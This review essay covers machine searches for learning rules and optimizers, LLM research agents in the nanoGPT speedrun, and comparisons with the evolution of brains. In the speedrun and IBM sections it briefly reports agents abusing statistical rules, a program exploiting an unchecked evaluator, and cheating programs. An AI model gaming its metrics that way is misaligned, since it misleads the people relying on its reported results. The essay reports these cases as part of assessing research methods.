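| Reacher | No | −2.1 (SAC) | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |
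| Pusher | No | −25.5 (PPO, SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

The evolved rules won on three of these eight tasks, and only one of the three had not been used to evolve them. The scores also make unstable rules look better than they are, because they record the best point in each training run, and agents trained with the evolved rules often got worse after that point. When Sygkounas and colleagues added the forbidden value estimate to CG-FPD, its best scores fell but its results became more consistent.

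Forbidding the standard methods did not produce a new principle. Planning with a learned model is an established idea, used in MuZero, for example. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are new combinations of existing mechanisms.

### An optimizer that improves on Muon

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the search for an optimizer among four language-model roles. A theorist suggests hypotheses, a designer turns them into programs, an engineer tests the programs and a reviewer scores them. The programs are written in a small special-purpose language, so a compiler can reject invalid ones before any training. If many candidates fail for the same reason, the system can add an operation to the language. The language already included Muon's orthogonalization as an operation.

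The search produced RS-MR, an extension of Muon. In slightly simplified form, its update is

$$U_t = s_t\, a_t\, \frac{\mathrm{polar}\big(\mathrm{rownorm}(m_t)\big)}{\alpha_t}.$$

Here $\mathrm{rownorm}$ scales the rows of the momentum matrix to the same size, $\mathrm{polar}$ orthogonalizes the result, and $\alpha_t$ damps large updates. Each block of the matrix has its own gates $s_t$ and $a_t$, both between 0 and 1. The gate $s_t$ is higher where the momentum and the gradient have recently agreed, and $a_t$ is higher where the proposed step agrees with the current gradient. PowerSign, from the 2017 search, applied a similar idea to individual weights.

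Li and colleagues tested RS-MR on a language model with 1.1 billion weights, trained on about 3 billion tokens. They measured how well the model predicts text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The model reached 0.7984 with RS-MR and 0.8029 with Muon, a 0.57% improvement. RS-MR needs only 0.4% more optimizer memory than Muon. Li and colleagues don't yet know why it works better, and they call for tests on larger models and longer runs.

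Some of RS-MR's lead over Muon may be due to selection, because Li and colleagues chose RS-MR using the final comparison, which covered 16 optimizers, including other candidates from the search. The baselines may also have been unequally tuned. AdamW finished 12% behind Muon, a much larger gap than one would expect from Muon's small lead in the carefully tuned comparison by Wen and colleagues.

*CliffSearch* (2026) describes a much smaller search, which kept eight optimizers for three generations and started from Muon, Adam and AdamW. Its most successful line of descent also built on Muon. One apparent improvement on AdamW came from fixing a bug in the parent's code.

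### Research agents in the nanoGPT speedrun

A research agent is a language model that runs its own experiments. It edits code, starts training runs, reads the results and decides what to try next, so it replaces the fixed search cycle as well as the mutations. Much of the evidence on such agents comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by Keller Jordan, the inventor of Muon. In one track, contestants try to train a language model with 124 million weights to a target loss in as few steps as possible, and may change only the optimizer and related settings.

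For two weeks in spring 2026, the company Prime Intellect let two agents work on this track, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents did about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents could read other contestants' code, and the winning optimizer combined several of their methods. Claude Code found one of these, Contra-Muon, only because people had restarted it, which made it check for new entries. People intervened about 100 times, and Claude Code often stopped to ask for directions despite instructions to continue alone.

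In one part of the experiment, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that were new. Under this rule, neither agent improved on the baseline.

In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a larger test of 18 language models, with 153 runs and no internet access. Agents in earlier tests had abused the statistical rules, so a record now had to hold on average over eight training runs with fixed random seeds. The agents started from a tuned version of Muon that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry had a claimed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, 17% below the baseline, in just under nine days on eight H200 chips. Opus 5 came second with 2,920. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones.

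Almost every model found the same ideas, and the differences in their results came from how well they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or because of a bug in their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and removed components that had stopped helping. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but better together. Such pairs are very hard for blind evolution to find.

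Knowing the theory did not remove the need for experiments. To orthogonalize a matrix, Muon repeatedly replaces each of the matrix's stretching factors $\sigma$ with

$$a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5.$$

After six rounds with the usual constants, the factors lie between 0.68 and 1.13. The language model Kimi K3 calculated constants that brought the factors to within 0.1% of 1, which is almost exact orthogonalization. These constants did not improve the training loss, which was 3.289, compared with 3.287 for the usual ones.

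Kimi K3 did this calculation in Prime Agent, a program that gives a model a permanent Python workspace for its experiments. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K3 set 19 verified records using the program in an 85.5-hour run. Models made more small side experiments in Prime Agent than in other software, but this had little effect on their final records.

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, came to a different conclusion about the surrounding software. In their system, Arbor, one agent maintains a tree of hypotheses and sends other agents to test them. In 48 hours Arbor reduced the step count of a tuned Muon baseline from 3,325 to 3,237.5, or by 2.6%. Claude Code reached 3,287.5 in the same time, and Codex made no progress. Arbor's lead of 50 steps over Claude Code may be partly luck, since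 Prime Intellect found that two runs with the same model and software were about 54 steps apart after a day. Arbor also used the test seeds to decide whether to adopt a change, so its final score is slightly optimistic.

It is unclear whether these improvements carry over to large models. Prime Intellect is not convinced that they do, though Muon came out of the speedrun and did carry over. Counting steps also ignores how long each step takes, which favors methods with slow matrix arithmetic.

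### What does the evolutionary loop add?

A simpler alternative to evolution is to ask the language model for many separate programs, showing it only the task description each time, and keep the best one. If this did as well, evolution's results would come from the model's knowledge and the number of attempts, not from building on earlier programs.

IBM Research tested such searches with GPT-5-mini in two papers. The three evolutionary systems were OpenEvolve (an open version of AlphaEvolve) and the newer AdaEvolve and EvoX. The five tasks were two scheduling problems, a plan for moving data between cloud servers, and two geometric puzzles. The researchers ran 40 independent searches of 200 candidates each for every combination of system and task.

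In September 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues showed in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the ranking of the systems depends on the budget. Researchers usually compare such systems on one to three runs. On the cloud task, EvoX was the worst of the three with one run and the best with 40. On a task of scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve did best when each run stopped after 40 candidates. Its top program there scored over four times as high as any earlier result, but it had scheduled only one of the 100 transactions, and the evaluator had not checked that the schedule was complete.

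A month later, the same group compared evolution with independent sampling in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). They found that an evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains earlier programs, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Giving both methods the same number of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times the computation. With equal tokens, and after removing programs that cheated, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on a puzzle called the Heilbronn problem. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so its advantage might have grown with a larger budget.

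None of the five tasks was a search for a learning rule. In such searches, generating tokens usually takes a small share of the compute. In the search by Sygkounas and colleagues, testing a candidate could take as much as five GPU-hours, so trying six times as many candidates would take nearly six times as much compute. Comparing methods by number of candidates is fairer in such cases. But even by that measure, evolution's advantage in the IBM data was 6% or less on every task except the Heilbronn problem.

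In *EvoX*, published in February 2026, before both critiques, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues tried to improve the loop itself. They argue that systems such as AlphaEvolve get stuck because their rules for choosing parents never change. When progress stalls, EvoX has a language model write a new rule for choosing parents and prompts. With 100 candidates per task, it beat other open systems on 96% of the mathematical and systems tasks. On a problem of placing models on GPUs, it scored 30.52, compared with 26.26 for the best of the others. On what appears to be the same problem, the 40 EvoX runs in the IBM study averaged no more than 26.26, perhaps because they used a different language model. EvoX's main comparisons are with human designs and other evolutionary systems, so they do not test the objection that independent sampling might do as well.

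The loop probably helps most on tasks that allow a long series of small improvements. Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn results this way, and the explanation fits an earlier study, *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026). Zhang and colleagues analyzed 72,000 candidates that 15 language models had written for eight tasks, from planning routes to discovering equations. The best models made frequent small improvements and stayed close to good solutions. How often a model improved on the best score so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the quality of its first attempts, and the novelty of its candidates explained almost nothing. The link between frequent improvement and final results is partly built in, since a search that improves more often will tend to finish higher. However, results also changed as predicted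 when Zhang and colleagues mixed models with different habits.

Optimizer design in the speedrun looks like a task of this kind. Kimi K3's 19 records and Fable 5's gains late in its run came from improving earlier results, so feedback from experiments may matter more here than on most of the IBM tasks. Testing this would require giving independent samples the same number of training runs.

### Why so few candidates are enough

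The searches differ enormously in how many candidates they needed:

| Search | Source of new candidates | Starting point | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Random mutation | Empty program | Roughly $10^{13}$ |
| Lion (one run) | Random mutation | AdamW | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| DQNReg | Random mutation | DQN's loss | About 20,000 |
| DiscoPOP | GPT-4 | Known losses | About 100 |
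| Sygkounas and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Rules written by the model | 240 per population |
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Muon and published variants | About 10,000 training runs |

Testing fewer candidates doesn't always take less computation. The agents in the last row used 14,000 chip-hours and the search for Lion used about 72,000, but the agents ran on H200s, which are so much faster than the older chips used for Lion that the agents probably did more arithmetic.

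A good starting point and ready-made parts explain some of the reduction in candidates tested, with or without a language model. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025) used an ordinary genetic algorithm to combine momentum, Adam's terms, sign updates and other known parts. In 50 generations of 50 candidates, at most 2,500 in total, it found an optimizer that scored 2.6% better than Adam across several image tasks.

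The rest of the saving comes mainly from what the language model has read. In Levin's bound, $t/P$, this knowledge raises $P$, the probability that the searcher assigns to the right program in advance. For a blind guess at AdamW in the toy language, $P$ is $2^{-360}$. A language model asked for a good optimizer may well write AdamW on its first attempt, so its $P$ is close to 1.

The same applies to new rules made from known parts. If a better optimizer combines three of 50 published techniques, there are 19,600 possible combinations, so finding the right one takes about 14 bits of search. That is feasible with the number of training runs in the May experiment. Specifying the same techniques in basic operations could take hundreds of bits. The difference comes from decades of human research, which the candidate counts do not include.

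The results fit this explanation. RS-MR extends Muon, the rules from Sygkounas and colleagues recombine known mechanisms, and the agents in the May speedrun stopped improving when they had to avoid known ideas. Of these experiments, that restricted test came closest to a search without human knowledge, but it was short, its baseline was already strong, and much better models have appeared since. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new ideas in its August runs was due to the contest or to a limit of the models.

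These searches are therefore good evidence of how fast AI can now improve learning rules, at least on small models. For example, a single agent started with an optimizer that people had already tuned and cut the number of training steps by 17% in nine days. But the searches don't reliably show how hard such rules are to find without prior knowledge, because a language model never samples evenly from the space of all programs and, unlike biological evolution, has read about earlier designs. Blind searches such as AutoML-Zero are more informative about that difficulty, even though people chose their operations and tasks.

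## How close is the analogy with the evolution of brains?

Natural selection shows that a blind search can find a powerful learning algorithm. How much this reveals about machine search depends on how similar the two processes are, and on how much of an animal's ability comes from its learning rule rather than from the wiring it is born with.

### How much fits in a genome?

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, works through the numbers. The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each carries two bits and the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, each with more than 1,000 synapses, the connections through which neurons affect one another. Naming the neuron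 at the other end of a synapse takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits. The full list would take

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The estimate leaves out the strengths of the synapses, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body, so the real gap is wider. The marbled lungfish has a genome over 40 times as large as ours, but even that would be about 15,000 times too small for a list of the human brain's connections.

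The argument doesn't apply to every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table with one bit for every possible pair of its neurons would take about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

For a large brain, the genome must instead contain rules for growing the connections. Such rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbors" wires a grid of any size, and other rules match neurons by the molecules on their surfaces. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, may consist of many copies of one basic circuit, which the genome would need to describe only once.

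The genome's size sets only an upper limit on the length of the brain's learning rule. That limit, 6 billion bits, is nearly 17 million times the length of AdamW in the toy language, so the argument doesn't show that the rule is only a few lines long. The genome could contain long wiring instructions and a short learning rule, or hundreds of learning rules for different kinds of synapse. The argument excludes only a separate, arbitrary rule for each of the $10^{14}$ synapses, which would not fit in the genome.

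Experiments on real brains don't point to a single short rule either. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together, and this became the dominant theory of learning in neuroscience. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) reports that neuroscientists had long suspected the theory was incomplete.

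Even if biologists could identify all the DNA involved in learning, its length would depend on what the cell already provides. A gene can change how synapses behave only because the cell can read genes and build proteins, much as a one-line call to Muon works only because a library contains the rest of the code.

### Growing a network from a small "genome"

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how small a set of wiring rules can be and still produce a working network. They gave every neuron a binary label, ten bits long in the simplest case. A second, much smaller network represents the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates all the weights of the large network.

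In each round, the researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network's output became the large network's starting weights in the next round. They ran 500 rounds for handwritten digits. The table shows the large network's accuracy with the generated weights, before any further training. Compression is the number of weights in the large network divided by the number in the small ones.

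| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A random guess would be right 10% of the time on either task. Shuffling the generated weights for the digits reduced accuracy to that level, so the small network had captured the pattern of connections as well as their typical sizes. On the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million weights played almost perfectly from the start, even after 3,500-fold compression. A simulated running cheetah was harder. Its network started out nearly as good as a trained one after 4.9-fold compression, but somewhat worse when compressed further.

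These ratios are far below 600,000, but larger networks may allow more compression, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit to each neuron's label but quadruples the number of possible connections. The wiring would have to be regular enough for a small network to predict it, and nobody has tested this at the scale of a brain.

Shuvaev and colleagues compressed the network's starting weights, but people still supplied its learning rule, gradient descent. On the photographs, the compressed networks began at a higher accuracy and then improved along the same curve as a network with random starting weights, so they did not learn faster.

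Zador suggested that a bottleneck might favor general-purpose wiring, because a small genome has no room for details that matter to only one task. The evidence for this is mixed. A network that started with compressed weights for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. But compressed weights for photographs helped a network learn to recognize house numbers just as much as a direct copy of all the original weights, despite being 92 times smaller.

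The training method also gave the artificial genome two advantages that real genomes lack. Each round wrote the results of learning back into the genome, as in Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired. Both networks improved by gradient descent, which is much faster than mutation and selection. The experiments show that a small genome can describe a capable network, but not how long natural selection would take to produce such a genome.

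### A learning rule evolved from 35 bits

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, applied evolution to the learning rule itself. (Later papers often date the experiment to 1991.) His networks had a single layer, with between two and seven inputs connected directly to one output. The change to a connection could depend only on four quantities available at that connection: its current weight $w$, the activity of its input $a$, the network's output $o$ and the correct answer $t$. Chalmers fixed the form of the rule as a weighted sum of these four and their six products:

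$$\Delta w = k_0\,(k_1 w + k_2 a + k_3 o + k_4 t + k_5 wa + k_6 wo + k_7 wt + k_8 ao + k_9 at + k_{10}\,ot).$$

The genome was a string of 35 bits. Five bits set the overall scale $k_0$, which could be zero or any power of two from 1/256 to 64, with either sign. Three bits set each of the other ten coefficients to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. The genome did not encode the starting weights, which were random, so a rule had to work from many different starting points.

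Chalmers used 30 tasks that a single-layer network can learn, such as reporting whether the fifth input was on or recognizing one particular pattern. Each run of evolution used 20 of them. To score a rule, he created a new network for each task, used the rule to adjust its weights over ten passes through the training examples, and then measured its average error. A score of 50% meant that the network had learned nothing, and 100% that it had learned perfectly.

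The population had 40 genomes, random at first. In each generation, genomes reproduced in proportion to their scores, 80% of them exchanged a stretch of bits with a partner, and every bit had a 1% chance of flipping. The best genome always survived. Chalmers ran this for 1,000 generations.

At the start, every rule scored between 40% and 60%. The best rules from ten runs scored between 79.2% and 98.3%, with an average of 92.3%. One of them, with a score of 98.0%, was

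$$\Delta w = 4a\,(t - o).$$

This is the delta rule, a standard human-designed method for such networks. If the correct answer is 1, the output is 0.3 and the input is on ($a = 1$), the weight rises by 2.8. If the input is off, the weight stays the same because the input did not contribute to the error. A second run found the delta rule with a lower learning rate, and two more found close variants. Chalmers estimated that about 20% of runs with similar settings found the delta rule.

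The coding scheme allows $2^{35}$ genomes (about 34 billion), of which 23,040, or about one in 1.5 million, encode the delta rule with some learning rate. A run tests about 40,000 genomes, so random sampling would include the delta rule in only about 3% of runs. Evolution did several times better, but it could succeed with so few trials mainly because Chalmers had chosen a small space he knew contained a good rule. He acknowledged this, and wrote that evolving backpropagation in the same way would take either a very complex coding or one rigged to allow it.

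Chalmers also varied the number of tasks. With a single task, the evolved rules averaged 89.7% on that task but only 53% on ten new ones, barely above chance. With about ten tasks, scores on new tasks were almost as high as on the tasks used in evolution, and with 20 they were 91.9%, compared with 92.3%. AutoML-Zero later showed the same effect when it wrote the answer to a single task into the program. Chalmers cautiously concluded that, in biology, constant environments favor innate mechanisms while varied ones favor general learning. He was cautious partly because real genomes also specify much of the brain's initial structure.

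### Searches for plasticity rules

Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) write in *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks* that the 1994 search by Bengio and colleagues, and a similar one, rediscovered mechanisms that resemble backpropagation. However, the 1994 network already had a backward pass.

Later searches have looked for learning rules that real synapses might follow. Jordan and colleagues evolved formulas for such rules in networks whose neurons communicate by brief pulses called spikes, as neurons in the brain do. The formulas could use only signals available at the synapse, and evolution started from random formulas. Each run took between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations.

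In one task, a neuron had to sort patterns of spikes into two classes, with a reward $R$ of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each synapse kept a trace $E$, which is positive if the neuron fired more than expected while that synapse was active. Some runs rediscovered a rule that people had already proposed:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(R-1)\,E.$$

After a correct answer, $R - 1$ is zero and nothing changes. A wrong answer produces a change of $-2\eta E$, which makes the neuron less likely to respond the same way again. Other runs produced new rules that scored 12% to 18% higher. One of these rules replaces the constant 1 with a running average that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the neuron at first learns from both successes and failures, and later only from failures.

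When the neuron received an exact error instead of a reward, about half of the runs found gradient descent or a close approximation. In a third task, a neuron had to detect a repeated pattern without feedback. Half of the runs succeeded, but their rules worked differently. One rule strengthened a synapse if the neurons it connected fired close together in either order, while another did so only if the sending neuron fired first. As in Finkelstein and Brum's search for optimizers, the researchers had supplied useful ingredients, such as the trace $E$.

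All of these searches applied one rule to every synapse of a given type. *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020) went to the other extreme and evolved a separate rule for each synapse. With $x$ for the activity of the sending neuron and $y$ for that of the receiving one, the rule was

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(A\,xy + B\,x + C\,y + D),$$

where every synapse had its own $\eta$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. Networks with random starting weights learned to drive a simulated car from images, although a version with only the coefficient $A$ could not. A design with five evolved numbers per synapse needs even more information than a list of all the weights, which a genome could not hold for a large brain.

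In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020), Pedersen and Risi also began with one rule per synapse, but periodically merged similar rules and continued training with the smaller set. The networks with fewer rules did better in environments they had not seen, which fits Zador's suggestion that a bottleneck favors general solutions.

Searching for a small set of shared rules from the start is harder, because the search can't improve the rules before it assigns synapses to them, and it can't assign the synapses until the rules are good. So although the shorter description generalized better, it was easier to find by starting from a much longer one. Zheng and colleagues similarly trained a neural optimizer first and then distilled it into a formula.

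### Many rules for the same memory

*Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* (Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues, 2025) studied larger networks of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. The simplest rules in the search had six adjustable numbers. The task was familiarity detection, which means responding more strongly to a pattern the network has seen before than to a new one.

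The search found one solution that changed only the connections between excitatory neurons and another that changed only the connections from inhibitory to excitatory neurons. When both kinds could change, it found a third solution with a different rule for the inhibitory connections. It did not find a satisfactory rule for either of the other two types of connection alone. It also began to fail when several complex rules had to work together, because it was hard to write a score that excluded networks with unrealistic activity.

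That search returned one solution at a time. *Meta-learning families of plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks using simulation-based inference* (Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a way to obtain whole families of rules by filtering candidates in stages. *Memory by a thousand rules* (Confavreux and others, 2025) collected thousands of sets of four rules, one for each type of connection, selected only for keeping the network's activity stable. Simple forms of memory, such as detecting novelty, appeared almost unavoidably. Most of the rules were unstable on their own, so they depended on the others in their set.

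*Memory by accident* offers an explanation. Many different combinations of weights keep a network stable, and the one it settles on depends on the inputs it has received. Suppose a rule keeps the combined weight of two synapses at 10, and divides any correction between them in proportion to how active each has been. If both start at 4 and are equally active, they end at 5 and 5. If the first has been three times as active as the second, they end at 5.5 and 4.5. Both outcomes are stable, but the difference between the weights now records past activity. The effect is stronger in larger networks and when more rules act together.

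Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Heterogeneous Synaptic Plasticity Rules via Large-Scale Neural Evolution*, also found many solutions in a detailed model of a mouse's visual cortex. They evolved 4,000 rules for 150 generations and scored them on how well the model detected changes between images and how realistic its activity was. 70 rules in the final population passed their filter. Nearly half of these had the same very simple form, in which the change in a synapse's strength depends only on whether the sending neuron fires. Others combined several signals, including reward, and performed about as well or slightly better.

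The formulas look shorter than they are, because each term has a separate coefficient for each of 289 types of connection. At 16 bits per coefficient, even a rule with one term takes about 4,600 bits, roughly as many as Celo2's network. The complete search covered more than 2,600 adjustable numbers, or about 42,000 bits. That is still less than a hundred-thousandth of the human genome, so the genome has plenty of room for a rule of this kind.

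The abundance of working rules suggests that simple memory is easy to evolve. A brain needs stable activity whether or not it has memory. If nearly every rule that provides stable activity also produces some memory, selection for stability alone would have provided a starting point for better learning, and the first step in the earlier model would have been small.

Thousands of stable sets could still be a tiny share of all possible sets, so finding them doesn't measure how common solutions are in the whole space. People had also narrowed the space beforehand by choosing the signals a rule could use. Recognizing a familiar pattern is far easier than learning a new skill, and solutions in AutoML-Zero's search space became much rarer as the tasks got harder. There are probably many ways to build a simple memory, but the rules that let a large brain learn complex skills may be much rarer.

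### Where biological and machine search differ

Biological and machine searches have the same two loops but differ in what the next generation inherits. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe natural selection as optimizing the brain's initial state, which gives the brain both reflexes and a greater potential for learning. Chalmers's search and the one that found Lion passed on only a learning rule, and every new network began with random weights. AutoML-Zero is closer to biological evolution because its programs also contain the model's structure and can set its starting values.

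Natural selection also acts on learning less directly. Chalmers and the Google teams scored each candidate on how well it learned, whereas natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, which reflects its strength, disease resistance and luck as well as its learning. Better learning may not be an advantage. Zador compares a species that has 98% of its adult ability at birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If their adult abilities are equal, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive and it reproduces sooner. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes too quickly for instinct, or when it eventually leads to greater ability.

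A search that scores learning directly should need fewer trials than evolution did, other things being equal. But evolution tests animals in the environment where they live rather than on proxy tasks, so it avoids one of the main causes of meta-overfitting. A species can still be badly adapted when its environment changes.

Evolution had far more time than program search. Zador writes of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. AutoML-Zero's main experiment tested about $10^{13}$ programs, only a hundred times fewer than one quadrillion. But it tested each program for less than a millisecond on a few small tasks, whereas evolution tests an animal over its lifetime.

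Only part of that time went into finding a learning rule. According to Zador, the basic organization of the neocortex, the part of the cortex found only in mammals, existed by about 100 million years ago. He sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that is absent in mice. If he is right, the basic learning machinery is much older than our species, and later evolution in the human lineage mostly changed how it was used.

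The genome also shapes the brain through development, which *Complex computation from developmental priors* describes as unpacking a genome into circuits suited to particular tasks. A single mutation in a growth rule can change a circuit everywhere it occurs in the brain. AutoML-Zero's programs had no comparable way to reuse a part. However, natural selection first had to produce development, along with cells and genes, whereas machine searches start with vectors, matrices and a working computer.

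Innate behavior makes it hard to judge how good the brain's learning rule is. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Instinct and learning often work together. A young rat forms a map of its surroundings the first time it explores outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, while the content of each map is learned. An animal that learns something after a few attempts may therefore owe its speed more to innate wiring than to a powerful learning rule.

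Ye and colleagues suggest that plasticity rules can also contain innate knowledge. After 100 training trials, a network using their best evolved rules detected changes between images more accurately than one trained with Adam, which needed nearly 5,000 times as many trials to catch up. However, this comparison doesn't count the trials used to find the rules. If evolution tested 4,000 rules in each of 150 generations with 100 training trials per task, it used 60 million trials on each task, about 120 times as many as Adam needed. The network learned quickly because the outer loop had already adapted its rules to these tasks. Similarly, comparing a young animal with an untrained network leaves out the experience of the animal's ancestors.

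Evolution improved bodies, wiring and learning together. This gave it a larger space to search but also more ways to succeed, since better instincts, sharper senses or longer parental care can make up for a weak learning rule. Jordan and colleagues note that searching for structure and plasticity together can produce better networks, but makes it hard to tell which is responsible. Likewise, we know from evolution that blind search can find the whole combination, but not how hard the learning rule alone was to find.

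Learning can also speed up evolution. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. An animal whose inherited wiring is nearly right can learn the rest and survive, so selection can favor wiring that would be useless without learning. Keesing and Stork simulated this with neural networks that had to recognize patterns. The inherited weights improved fastest when the networks learned an intermediate amount. Without learning, a nearly correct network gained no advantage, and with too much learning, good and bad starting weights led to similar results. In searches such as Lion's, every network starts from random weights, so there is no inherited wiring to improve in this way.

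## Would such a search find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's?

Natural selection produced brains that learn, and machine searches have produced short learning rules. Together these facts suggest an argument:

1. The brain's learning algorithm is short.
2. Trial and selection found it.
3. Machine search finds short learning rules at an affordable cost.
4. Therefore, a learning algorithm as good as the brain's is within reach of machine search.

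Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss older arguments of this kind by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by David Chalmers, who had evolved the delta rule 20 years earlier. Moravec and Chalmers concluded that engineers could match evolution by some method or other. The argument above relies on search specifically, so it also depends on how much computation the search would need.

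### Is the brain's learning algorithm short?

The size of the genome limits the algorithm only to a few billion bits, so evidence that it is much shorter has to come from the brain itself. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes a detailed case for a much shorter algorithm in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). He proposes that over 90% of the brain, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out like a neural network with random weights and produces no signals useful to the animal until it has learned something. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth and provides reflexes and the reward signals that train the larger part.

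Byrnes also thinks the whole cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm. An adult's cortex has a similar structure throughout, though it handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. One algorithm with different inputs and training signals could learn all of these, and it would take far less information to specify than a separate algorithm for each. Some parts of the cortex have three layers and others six, with gradual transitions between them. These transitions make sense if the parts are versions of one algorithm with different settings, because two unrelated algorithms, such as one for sorting and one for solving logic puzzles, have no useful versions in between.

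In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes goes further and argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet. He points out that evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, and that humans then invented farming, science and rockets without further redesign of the brain. He has also guessed that specifying the connections and settings of the cortex's perhaps 180 regions might take hundreds or a few thousand bits. That would be about the size of Celo2's network, but the guess leaves out the learning rule inside each region.

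A brain that learns from scratch need not have a short learning algorithm. Byrnes acknowledges that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would also fit his definition of learning from scratch. The case for a short algorithm therefore rests on the cortex being uniform, and he says opinions differ about that. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic writes that the brain seems far more complex than a large language model, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch. The critic expects a brain with a learning algorithm as simple as a language model's to perform much worse.

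The reward signals may also be complex. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of Byrnes's theory, cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea of a simple learning algorithm trained by a complicated built-in reward system. Songbirds may have such a system. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. A search that found only the general learning algorithm would still lack this machinery. Byrnes expects programmers to write their own reward functions, beginning with simple ones, but no one knows how well the algorithm would learn with those. Asterisk calls the theory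 "far from validated in its details".

Premise 1 is therefore plausible for the learning rule in the cortex, but much less so for everything that makes an animal learn well.

### What does evolution's success show?

Natural selection produced the brain, but it is less clear how likely this was. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, good algorithms for intelligence are common and small improvements lead to them, so most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. In the other, such algorithms are so rare that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life does. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this effect, which Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect, we may not be able to tell from our existence alone which possibility is true.

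Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. All of them would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favors hypotheses with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn about your room. Learning that it is one of the first ten favors heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

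The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no biological evidence. The Self-Sampling Assumption leaves the question open, so under it the evidence has to come from facts that observers would not automatically find on their planet.

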